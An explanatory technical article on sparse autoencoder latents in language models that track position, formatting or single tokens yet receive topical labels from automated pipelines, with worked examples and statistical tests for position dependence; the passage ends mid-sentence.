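# Sparse autoencoder latents that track position, formatting or other low-level signals but look like topics

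## What sparse autoencoder latents are and how they get their labels

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single one of these numbers rarely has a meaning that people can state. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on an existing model's activations to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction belongs to one entry of the autoencoder's hidden layer, called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing, such as mentions of a particular city or closing brackets in computer code.

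Training produces latents without names. A labeler, nearly always another language model, reads passages on which a latent is strongly active and labels it with a short description of what they have in common. Some latents track low-level signals, such as a token's distance from the start of the document, the length of the current line, or the token's word class. Such a latent can still get a topic label when the passages on which it is most active happen to seem to be about the same topic. Anyone who relies on that label will misunderstand what the model represents.

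### The two equations and the sparsity constraint

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activations of one token, a vector of $n$ numbers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the autoencoder by an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + b)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,z + c$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constant vectors. The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a vector $z$ of $M$ numbers, one per latent, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Row $i$ of $E$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. Its product with $\mathbf{x}$, plus a bias, measures how strongly the pattern is present. The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative results to zero, and its output is the latent's activation. To rebuild $\mathbf{x}$, the decoder multiplies each active latent's decoder direction, column $i$ of $D$, by that latent's activation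 and adds the results to $c$. Training brings the rebuilt vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ closer to $\mathbf{x}$.

Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the learned direction and the concept that the language model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" only for the learned direction. The distinction is useful because questioning a label means asking whether the direction matches the concept.

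A sparse autoencoder has more latents than input numbers. Without a constraint, it could copy its input perfectly by combining thousands of latents at once, and no single latent would need to mean anything. The sparsity constraint prevents this by allowing only a few latents to be active on each token. Three versions of this constraint are in common use.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of all activations, times a constant, to the training loss, so that every active latent has a cost in proportion to its size.
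- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold, learned in training, and sets everything below that threshold to zero while leaving larger values as they are.

If three latents have values of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.1 before this step, ReLU keeps all three, TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the first, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the first two. With ReLU, sparsity comes from the L1 penalty, which encourages fewer and smaller activations during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer TopK partly because the L1 penalty shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that should be large.

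With TopK, a latent can be inactive at a token merely because other latents were stronger there, which makes its label harder to check. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, train with TopK and then replace it with a fixed threshold, so that whether a latent fires no longer depends on the others. This makes it easier to state and test a rule for when a latent fires.

### Density

All three constraints limit how many latents are active at one token, but none prevents a single latent from being active at almost every token.

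The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active, meaning its activation is above zero. A latent that is active on 300 of 1,000 tokens has a density of 30%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when its density exceeds 10%.

The densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average number of latents active per token. The smaller Llama Scope autoencoders have 32,768 latents, of which about 50 are active at a typical token, so the average density is roughly 0.15%. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens is therefore active about 200 times as often as the average one. Dense latents are still an ordinary part of these dictionaries. He and colleagues aimed to keep the share of latents firing on more than 10% of tokens below 2%, which would allow about 650 of them in a dictionary of that size. Lieberum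 and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on the same layer. Most latents fired less often in the larger dictionaries, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained.

A latent's density depends on the text used to measure it, and can change a lot with how that text is split into contexts, the stretches that the model processes in one go. A latent that fires only on the first 20 tokens of every context would have a density of 31% in contexts of 64 tokens, which counts as dense, but 2% in contexts of 1,024 tokens, which does not. Context length also affects real dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with about 131,000 latents. They found that 15% of the latents never fired with contexts of 256 tokens, but 5% never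 fired with contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training.

### The public dictionaries and Neuronpedia

Training a large autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so most research on labels uses autoencoders that a few groups have released. Much of the evidence about dense latents comes from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced the successor in December 2025, with tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. The technical paper, also called *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes autoencoders on all layers of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

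Llama Scope does the same for Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues trained its 256 autoencoders, half with about 32,000 latents and half with about 128,000, on documents cut off at 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's dictionaries, which Gao and colleagues released with a viewer, are for GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model. They were trained on contexts of only 64 tokens, so none of their latents can have learned anything about what happens 500 tokens into a document.

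Most people see these latents on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts all the dictionaries just named. The site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, and by March 2025 its public data included more than 60 million latents and similar objects and more than 50 million explanations (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). In October 2026 it also listed autoencoders for the newer Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 model families.

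Neuronpedia gives each latent its own page. According to the site's help text, *SAE Features*, the page shows basic statistics, the tokens whose probability the latent raises or lowers most, the top examples (the snippets of text that activate it most strongly) and, for many latents, a label. GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote these labels from the top examples. Some labels have a score of up to 100, also produced with the help of a language model. Visitors can vote on a label, add their own, or type in any text to see where the latent activates.

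Researchers treat the labels with some caution. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Neuronpedia's labels to train a model to explain latents. They found that the labels varied a lot in reliability and first had a language model screen them for coherence, specificity and support from the examples. They did not consider even the labels that passed to be an established ground truth.

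### Automated labelling, step by step

Nobody can read examples for 30 million latents by hand, so the labels usually come from an automated procedure. It is based on 2023 work at OpenAI, in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues clearly describe a later version.

Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens from a large collection of web text through the language model and its autoencoder, and recorded where and how strongly each latent was active. For each latent, they then picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, or about two sentences. They put markers around the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the snippet. Many pipelines use only the snippets with the strongest activations, but Paulo and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole range of activation strengths.

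A language model called the explainer then writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, asking it to describe concisely what the marked text had in common and telling it that it need not mention uninformative examples. For one latent, whose snippets included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The explainer had only the snippets to work from. Paulo and colleagues expected this method to work poorly for latents that stay active over longer stretches of text, and left those for future work.

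In the last step, a second language model, the scorer, tests the label. It receives the label and a fresh set of snippets, without the activations. In the simplest version, detection, it decides for each snippet whether the latent is active somewhere in it. For the "retreat" latent, it should pick out the snippets about going back and reject one about frozen pizzas. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive snippets per latent when they compared ways of writing labels, with ten active snippets from each tenth of the activation range. A good score is evidence that the label carries information about where the latent fires, but how strong this evidence is depends heavily on which inactive snippets the scorer had to reject.

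Some pipelines don't test labels separately. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 contexts that activated each sampled latent most strongly, and GPT-4o both wrote the description and rated the pattern's consistency from 1 to 5. That rating can reveal inconsistency among the 20 contexts, but it doesn't cover the thousands of weaker activations, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

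Automated labelling is attractive because it is cheap. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. The group also found that the models' explanations resembled human-written ones, so replacing the explainer model with a careful human may not help much if the human sees the same snippets.

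### Three numbers used to check a label

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a scorer gives each snippet a number for how likely the latent is to be active. It is the probability that a randomly chosen active snippet has a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three active snippets receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two inactive ones receive 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.5 is wrong), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

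Balanced accuracy is used for yes-or-no answers. It averages the share of active snippets that the scorer marks as active and the share of inactive snippets that it marks as inactive. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a label is useless. If 300 of 1,000 snippets are active, a scorer that always answers "inactive" has an ordinary accuracy of 70% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as for coin flips. For a latent active in one snippet out of 1,000, the same scorer would have an ordinary accuracy of 99.9%. The two measures are equal when a test uses equal numbers of active and inactive snippets.

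Spearman rank correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks of the values (smallest, second smallest and so on) instead of the values themselves. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if there is no steady trend. For example, if a latent's activation is 8, 3, 2 and 1 at the 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th token of a document, its correlation with position is exactly -1, even though the drop is far from a straight line. But if a latent is active only in the middle of a range, its activation rises and then falls, so the correlation can be near 0 even when position fully determines the activation. Paulo and colleagues used the same statistic to compare detection scores with human ratings of 81 labels and got 0.59, which means the labels people liked tended to score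 higher, with plenty of exceptions.

### Reading a published label

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a latent from an autoencoder for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its baseline label described mentions of land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets. Han and colleagues had language-model agents draft several explanations from the latent's top examples, write new sentences to test each one, and revise it according to how the latent responded. The agents concluded that the latent detects the token "terrestrial" itself and, more weakly, some fragments of the word. The only sign of a broader topic was a faint response to "aquatic" when it appeared in a list beside "terrestrial". This conclusion is itself a language model's interpretation of a limited number of tests, but the agents did check their explanations against new activations before settling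 on one, which single-pass labelling does not do.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the site includes live testing because top examples can mislead. Few labels are tested this way before someone uses them. A latent's page typically shows a short, fluent label, text snippets that seem to support it, an activation density and perhaps a score, and the researcher has to decide whether to believe the label.

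## How a low-level signal gets a topical label

A topical label can be wrong even when every snippet is genuine and the explainer describes the snippets correctly. The error usually comes earlier, from how the pipeline picked the snippets and what they leave out. An invented latent illustrates this more clearly than a real one because its rule is known.

### Ranking by strength

Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on each of the first 20 tokens of a document, or 10.5 if the token is part of a name, and 0 on every later token. If 3,000 out of 10,000 documents have a name in their first 20 tokens, the latent's maximum activation is 10.5 in those 3,000 documents and 10 in the other 7,000.

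The 40 strongest snippets all contain names, and in each snippet the strongest token belongs to the name. "Names of people and places" is a sensible label for those snippets but a bad description of the latent, which fires on all 10,000 openings and on none of the names that come later in a document. The top examples would look just as convincing if only 40 of the 10,000 openings contained a name.

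The name contributes less than 5% of the activation, but it decides the whole ranking. To see why, write a token's activation as

$$a = m + e$$

where $m$ is the main signal (here, being near the start of the document) and $e$ is a smaller contribution from something else. For two tokens at which $m$ has reached its maximum, the difference in activation is just the difference in $e$. So once more snippets reach that maximum than the explainer will see, the top examples are simply the ones with the largest $e$, however small $e$ is. The main signal determines whether the latent fires and then drops out of the comparison.

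This can happen even if the main signal has no flat top. If the activation started at 10 and fell by 0.1 with every token, a name would make up for five tokens of distance, and the strongest examples would be documents whose first token belongs to a name. But $e$ does have to follow something recognizable. If it were random noise, the top examples would be a random selection of openings, and the explainer would probably write something vague.

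GPT-2 small has a latent similar to the invented one. Gao and colleagues found that the third densest latent in their dictionaries always activates on the first token of the context. Its most common activation is between 14.6 and 14.8, and values that large occur only at the first token. The latent also activates weakly at many later positions, which brings its density to about 30%. They found no meaning in these weak activations and suspected interference with the first-position direction. The latent's strongest examples are therefore all first tokens, so something other than position must determine how they rank.

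Newer models also have latents of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports 62 latents for Llama 3.1 that fire almost exclusively at the opening position, where the model's activations are unusually large. Some pipelines skip that position. Paulo and colleagues, for example, discarded activations on the beginning-of-text token when they labelled Gemma latents, because they had heard that these autoencoders were not trained on it. If a latent also fired on the next 19 tokens, this filter would leave those activations in.

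Sampling snippets from the whole range of activation strengths works better than using only the strongest. In a random draw of 40 openings for the invented latent, about 28 would contain no name, and a careful reader would reject the label "names". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares explanation pipelines across four text collections, but its explainer still used the ten highest-activating sentences for each latent.

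### What a snippet leaves out

An explainer given a representative sample of document openings still lacks their position in the document. In the 32-token snippets used by Paulo and colleagues, the active tokens can appear anywhere, and the prompt doesn't include where in the document each snippet came from. The explainer can describe the snippets' wording, grammar and subject, but it can only guess at their position.

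If a snippet begins where the document begins, the invented latent produces 20 marked tokens followed by 12 unmarked ones. A careful explainer might notice that this pattern recurs, but it couldn't tell that the snippet's first token was also the document's first token. The names would also stand out in the activation strengths listed next to the snippet, since they are the only tokens at 10.5. A pipeline that marks only the strongest token in each snippet removes the clue that the 20-token pattern provides.

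Latents that track the length of a line raise the same difficulty. A latent might fire between 60 and 70 characters after the last line break. If the snippet doesn't include that line break, the explainer sees only some words from the second half of a line, and it can mistake their topic for what the latent tracks.

Better instructions cannot supply the missing information. In the prompt they used to screen labels, Meng and colleagues told the judge to compare the meaning, linguistic function or structural role of the marked words, and not to reward explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. This rule would catch a label such as "football" on a latent that responds to the word "the" and happens to have match reports as its top examples. But being part of a name is a property of the marked word itself, so if the markers cover only the strongest tokens, the label "names"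 fits every example and a judge who follows the prompt should give it the top rating.

### Places in a text have their own subject matter

A latent that depends only on position can get a topical label because certain places in a text tend to have certain contents. Encyclopedia articles open by naming and defining their subject. News reports often begin with a city and an event, and code files often begin with a licence notice. Items in a recipe's ingredient list start with a quantity.

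Delisle and Tan trained their autoencoders on Wikipedia text, with one document per input. Any examples collected from that text for the 62 latents that fire at the opening position would all come from the beginning of a document. "Introductions of people, places and works" would be a fair summary of them, even if the article's subject had no effect on the activation.

Sampling across activation strengths doesn't help here, because the weak examples come from the same positions in documents as the strong ones. The label will also correctly predict many activations on similar text. It fails only when the position and the subject don't occur together, as with a biography in the middle of a long document or an opening that introduces nobody.

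A real latent can also mix position and content. Sun and colleagues describe latent 4341 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, which responds to the beginnings of sentences and is particularly strong on topic sentences, which announce what a paragraph is about. A reader who saw only its top examples would probably find them full of subject matter and could easily conclude that the latent responds to some of it.

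Individual words also tend to appear in particular contexts. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning latent that fires on the word "wait". The word often appears when a model gives up on a plan and tries another, so "reconsidering an approach" looks like a good label. But the latent also fires where "wait" has nothing to do with reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance". A text can also describe someone abandoning a blocked route without using the word.

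### Examples from too few documents

Ranking examples by activation strength can give a latent a topical label by drawing several of the top examples from one document. This can happen when a latent stays active over long stretches of text and one document happens to produce strong activations. If five of the snippets come from the same article about beekeeping, the explainer describes beekeeping, whatever the latent responds to.

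The obvious remedy is to take at most one snippet from each document. Wang and colleagues did this in a blinded test of 1,000 latents, picked at random from the 65,536 in an autoencoder for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each latent, they took ten contexts that activated it strongly, each from a different document. A latent passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for it.

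Only 17.2% of the latents passed. A latent also failed if its contexts had nothing in common, and an accurate explainer might have given such a latent a vague label or none, so the failure rate doesn't measure how many published labels are wrong. But the low pass rate is a reason to doubt a high-level label before looking at any examples, at least for autoencoders of this type. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the training objective, which rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the wording and formatting at each token along with the meaning. When they instead trained one on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of the latents passed the same test.

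### Latents whose topic changes with the text

The number of documents matters most for what Sun and colleagues call context-binding latents. These dense latents, found mainly in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, fire on long unbroken stretches of tokens, and position does not explain when they fire. They seem to have a clear topic within any one text, but the topic changes from text to text.

Sun and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, explain latent 7541 in layer 12 many times, each time from five examples. When all five came from the same text, the explanations were specific. One was "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", another was about the *Beautiful Creatures* book series, and a third was about trauma and children's mental health. When the five came from different texts, the model wrote explanations that could apply to almost any page of prose,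 such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" and "Referring to a specific action or event that is happening or has happened".

Any one of the specific explanations would be a very believable label if it appeared alone on a web page with five supporting snippets, but at most one of them can be what the latent means.

Latents 7541 and 2009 are an antipodal pair, meaning that they have nearly opposite directions and together represent one line in activation space. In a text about a casino for sale, 7541 fired on facts about the casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Activation often switches from one latent in such a pair to the other when the text moves to another topic or entity.

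Patterns of this sort could be a coincidence that an imaginative reader has imposed on the text, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. They used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it generates text. The test had four steps:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and recorded the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent of a pair was active.
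2. The model continued the text without any steering, and Gemini judged whether the continuation was closer to the phrases of one latent, closer to those of the other, or unclear.
3. The model continued the same text again, once with steering towards each latent. For this, Sun and colleagues removed the part of the activations that lay along the pair's directions and added the chosen direction at twice the strength it had previously had in that text.
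4. Gemini judged the new continuations in the same way.

Sun and colleagues counted a flip whenever steering changed the verdict, then measured the fraction of flips that went in the intended direction. This corrects for texts that were already heading towards one of the two topics. If steering merely disturbed the text, about half of the flips should go in the intended direction by chance. The fraction was 81.5% for the pair 15275 and 11449 in layer 13, and 76.5% for the pair 14906 and 14599 in layer 12. They set the threshold for calling a latent context-binding at 75%, a value they chose for illustration.

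They then repeated the judgements using phrases from other texts for comparison, and Gemini answered "unclear" far more often. For the pair 7541 and 2009, one of the eleven with the best flip results, it answered "unclear" in 4.3% of cases with phrases from the same text and 71.1% with phrases from other texts. The other ten pairs were similar, ranging from 2.4% to 5.1% with phrases from the same text and from 53.1% to 79.8% with phrases from other texts.

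Sun and colleagues cautiously favour the idea that such a direction works as a register, a storage place in a computer whose contents change while its function stays the same. On this reading, the direction has no topic of its own, and the model uses it to track which of the text's current ideas is active. The steering results fit this reading well, since pushing along the direction brought up ideas specific to the text at hand.

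But the direction could also stand for one general property that is hard to name. For example, it might separate the thing a passage describes from what people are doing about it. That would fit the casino and its buyer and, more loosely, healthcare and the press conference. The property would take a specific form in each text, so steering towards it would also produce something specific. A judge given five seemingly unrelated phrases, with no word for what they share, would very often answer "unclear".

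Both readings therefore predict the same results, and Sun and colleagues find the second difficult to rule out. They also expect some loss of detail for any latent when its examples come from different texts, because explanations tend to overfit the text they come from. To separate the two readings, someone would have to state the general property in words and show that it predicts which member of the pair will fire in new texts. A failed attempt would provide little evidence either way, since the right property might be one nobody has thought of.

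The disagreement makes little practical difference to somebody checking a label, because "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet" is wrong on either reading. Context-binding latents belong with the other mislabelled latents because their labels come from the choice of documents, and a second sample from other documents is enough to reveal the error. However, they are not low-level signals in the way that position latents are, and if the register reading is correct, they have a lot to do with meaning.

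### Earlier accounts of the same illusion

Researchers noticed that top examples are weak evidence of meaning long before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. The usual method in image recognition was to look at the images that activate a single unit most strongly and ask what they have in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) also applied this method to random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of many units. The top images for a random direction looked just as coherent as those for a unit, and the paper concluded that individual units were no better a place to look for meaning than random mixtures.

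*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) casts doubt on this conclusion. The paper applied random rotations to the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier, and measured how well the active regions of single units and of the resulting mixtures of units overlapped with labelled objects and textures in the images. For most concepts, a single unit matched better than any mixture found. Units and mixtures therefore differed, even though their top images had looked equally meaningful.

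Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem in a language model and called it an "interpretability illusion", a name still in use. They represented each sentence by the values of 768 neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences with the highest value for a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

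Neuron 221 was not a special case. Pairs of annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four text collections, a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns. The 14% matters when a label rests on a handful of snippets, because annotators found those patterns in sentences that no neuron or direction had selected.

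Bolukbasi and colleagues identified three causes. The four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so a neuron's top sentences come from a different region in each collection. Sentences close together in that space also tend to be about similar things, so the top ten share a subject even if the direction has none. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others, and the number they reported per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6.

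Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from all the others accounted for 48% of the top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed these outliers.

Some signals did hold across all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked which tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. The quotation mark did so for the most neurons (125), followed by "can" (120) and "is" (99). Most of the other tokens near the top were common verbs and pronouns. So people often saw topics in the top sentences, but the patterns that carried over to new text were mostly closer to grammar and punctuation. These results are for whole sentences and ordinary neurons, and the percentages may be quite different for sparse autoencoder latents, which training pushes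 towards firing on few tokens.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets, and later researchers took this up. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token. Its top prompts come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of prompts included text from at least two of them. The researchers took this as a sign that the neurons behaved consistently, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

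Using a mix of datasets protects well against patterns specific to one of them. The invented latent would easily pass this check, because encyclopedia articles, court opinions and forum posts all have a first 20 tokens, and enough of them mention a name there to fill every list of top examples.

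## Testing whether a latent depends on position in the text

Testing whether a latent depends on position requires the latent's value at every token of many whole contexts, along with each token's position in its context. A page of top examples doesn't provide this data. The available tests differ mainly in how they summarize the data, and every summary misses some position latents.

Position can be measured from different starting points. A context-position latent depends on the distance from the start of the input, a paragraph latent on the distance from the start of the paragraph, and a sentence latent on the distance from the start of the sentence. The invented latent, which fires on the first 20 tokens of a document, is a context-position latent if every input starts at the beginning of a document. It is also useful for checking the tests.

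### Correlation with distance

Sun and colleagues looked for position latents among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer. They ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model. At each token $t$, they computed the projection of the activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ on the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$:

$$p_i(t) = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_t$$

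They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the start of the input, from the last newline (a proxy for the start of a paragraph) and from the last full stop (a proxy for the start of a sentence). They counted a latent as a position latent of a given type if its absolute correlation with that distance was above 0.4.

A negative correlation means the projection is highest just after the boundary, and a positive correlation means it grows with distance. The two latents in an antipodal pair have nearly opposite projections, so their correlations have nearly the same absolute value, and two flagged latents can reflect a single signal.

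Sun and colleagues chose 0.4 because their plots showed groups of outliers separate from the other latents, and they don't expect the cutoff to sort every latent correctly. The cutoff is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance in the ranks, so most of a flagged latent's variation can come from something other than position. For example, latent 4341 still counts as a sentence latent even though it activates more strongly on topic sentences.

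Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, whereas those that track position in the context occur throughout the model. Sun and colleagues think it makes sense for a model to represent position densely, since position matters at every token. To predict a full stop, for example, the model has to track how far into the sentence it is. If a dense latent in layer 5 has a topical label, it is therefore worth checking whether the latent tracks distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context.

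These results come from one model with one dictionary per layer, and the search covered only dense latents. The invented latent has a density of 2% in contexts of 1,024 tokens, so the search would have skipped it.

### Why projections instead of activations

Suppose a projection falls smoothly from 8 to 1 over a context and the latent fires only above 6. The activation is then zero at most tokens, and because those zeros tie in the ranking, much of the trend disappears. Sun and colleagues used projections because they expected the direction to encode position whether or not the latent fires.

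*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports this choice. It applies the same projection to tokens after a latent has fired and finds that the signal along the decoder direction persists. The signal can therefore still be present when the latent's activation is zero.

OpenAI's 2024 dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small also had latents that tracked position. The two densest latents were the same in every dictionary, even when the training differed. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the context. The other was active on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning, except at the first token, which had its own latent. The researchers suspected that TopK was removing the weaker activations of the two densest latents, so that the smooth trend was only partly visible. The contexts were also only 64 tokens long, so the trends covered a small range of positions.

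Projections onto the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ can mislead somebody checking a label, because a label describes when the latent fires, and that depends on the encoder direction instead. Other latents whose directions overlap with $\mathbf{d}_i$ also contribute to the projection. It is therefore safer to compute both the projection, to test whether the direction carries position, and the activation, to test whether the latent's firing follows position.

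### Separating sentences from paragraphs

In ordinary prose, most newlines come right after a full stop, so the first tokens of a paragraph are close to both. Sun and colleagues found that latents highly correlated with distance from the last newline also tended to be highly correlated with distance from the last full stop, and vice versa.

Suppose a latent tracks only position in the sentence, with a projection that falls steadily from the first token to the last. If every sentence has 20 tokens and every paragraph has two sentences, the latent's absolute correlation with the distance from the last newline is 0.50, which is high enough to classify it as a paragraph latent. With three sentences per paragraph, the correlation is 0.33, which is too low. The test would therefore classify the same latent differently on news reports with short paragraphs than on essays with long ones.

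Sun and colleagues counted a latent that passed both the sentence and paragraph tests as a sentence latent in their chart of latent types by layer, because they trusted the sentence test more. The number of paragraph latents in the chart therefore depends partly on this choice.

Holding one distance constant separates the two types better. For example, one test is to compare the tenth token in each of a paragraph's first three sentences. A latent that tracks position in the sentence should have about the same value at all three tokens, while one that tracks position in the paragraph should change steadily from one sentence to the next.

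Some latents may fit neither type. The sparsity constraint only weakly constrains latents that are active so often, and Sun and colleagues point out that a dictionary can represent two related directions equally well with two mixtures of them. A latent that responds to both distances could be such a mixture, in which case neither "start of sentence" nor "start of paragraph" is quite the right label.

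### What a rank correlation misses

A rank correlation detects steady trends, which many position latents don't have. The table gives the results for four idealized latents in contexts of 1,024 tokens. Position completely determines each latent's activation, which is constant wherever the latent fires and zero elsewhere.

| Where the latent fires | Density | Absolute Spearman correlation | Mutual information |
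|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Tokens 1 to 20 | 2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Tokens 1 to 512 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Tokens 413 to 612 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Only the third latent would pass the cutoff of 0.4. The fourth fires in the exact middle of the context, so its rise and fall cancel out in the correlation. The second, which is the invented latent without its small bonus for names, fails because 98% of its values are tied at zero. The same latent would have a correlation of 0.80 in contexts of 64 tokens.

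These figures are for activations. The projection may do better if it also trends with position below the threshold, but a projection that peaks in the middle of the context has the same problem as the fourth latent.

The last column uses a measure from earlier work on neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looks for position neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, by calculating the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active. Let $f_t$ be the share of contexts in which the neuron is active at position $t$, and $f$ its share over all $T$ positions. Then:

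$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

$I$ is zero if the neuron is equally likely to fire at every position, and positive if $f_t$ rises, falls or oscillates. The researchers used contexts of 2,048 tokens and selected neurons with $I$ above 0.05.

This procedure found patterns that a rank correlation could easily miss. Many neurons in the smaller models were active in several separate ranges of positions and silent in between. In the second layer of the smallest model (125 million parameters), ten neurons of this kind had similar ranges, each shifted slightly from the next, and together they covered all the positions. Models with 13 billion parameters or more had no neurons of this kind. Their position neurons followed coarser patterns, such as firing only before a certain position. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024)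 applies the same procedure to GPT-2 medium and finds position neurons with various patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2.

However, a fixed cutoff for mutual information works poorly for rare latents. With natural logarithms, a latent that fires on exactly the first 20 of 2,048 tokens gets 0.055 and barely passes. One that fires on only the first token gets 0.004. Dividing $I$ by the entropy of the latent's firing, the largest value $I$ could have at that density, corrects for this and gives 1 for all four latents in the table.

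### Variance across positions

Mutual information uses only whether a latent fires. To use its strength as well, one can average the latent's value at each position over many contexts, which gives a curve, and then measure how much of the total variance the curve accounts for:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(\bar{a}_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

Here $\bar{a}_t$ is the latent's average activation at position $t$, and the denominator is the variance over all tokens in all contexts. $R$ is 1 if position fully determines the latent's activation and close to 0 if the curve is flat. All four latents in the table have $R = 1$.

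Real values also vary with the text. Suppose the fourth latent has a projection of 10 on tokens 413 to 612 and 0 elsewhere, and the wording at each token adds or subtracts 2 at random. The curve still goes from 0 to 10 and back, with a variance of 15.7. The wording adds a variance of 4, so $R$ is 15.7/19.7, or about 80%. The rank correlation is still zero.

The same idea works for any stated rule. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* scores a yes-or-no rule by how much of a neuron's variance it removes:

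$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 where the rule applies, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens where it does. We can use it to compare two explanations of the invented latent. Suppose one token in 20 belongs to a name, regardless of its position in the document. The rule "among the first 20 tokens" then removes more than 99.9% of the variance, while "part of a name" removes less than 0.001%, even though names filled every top example.

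*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) goes a step further and splits a model's activations into four parts:

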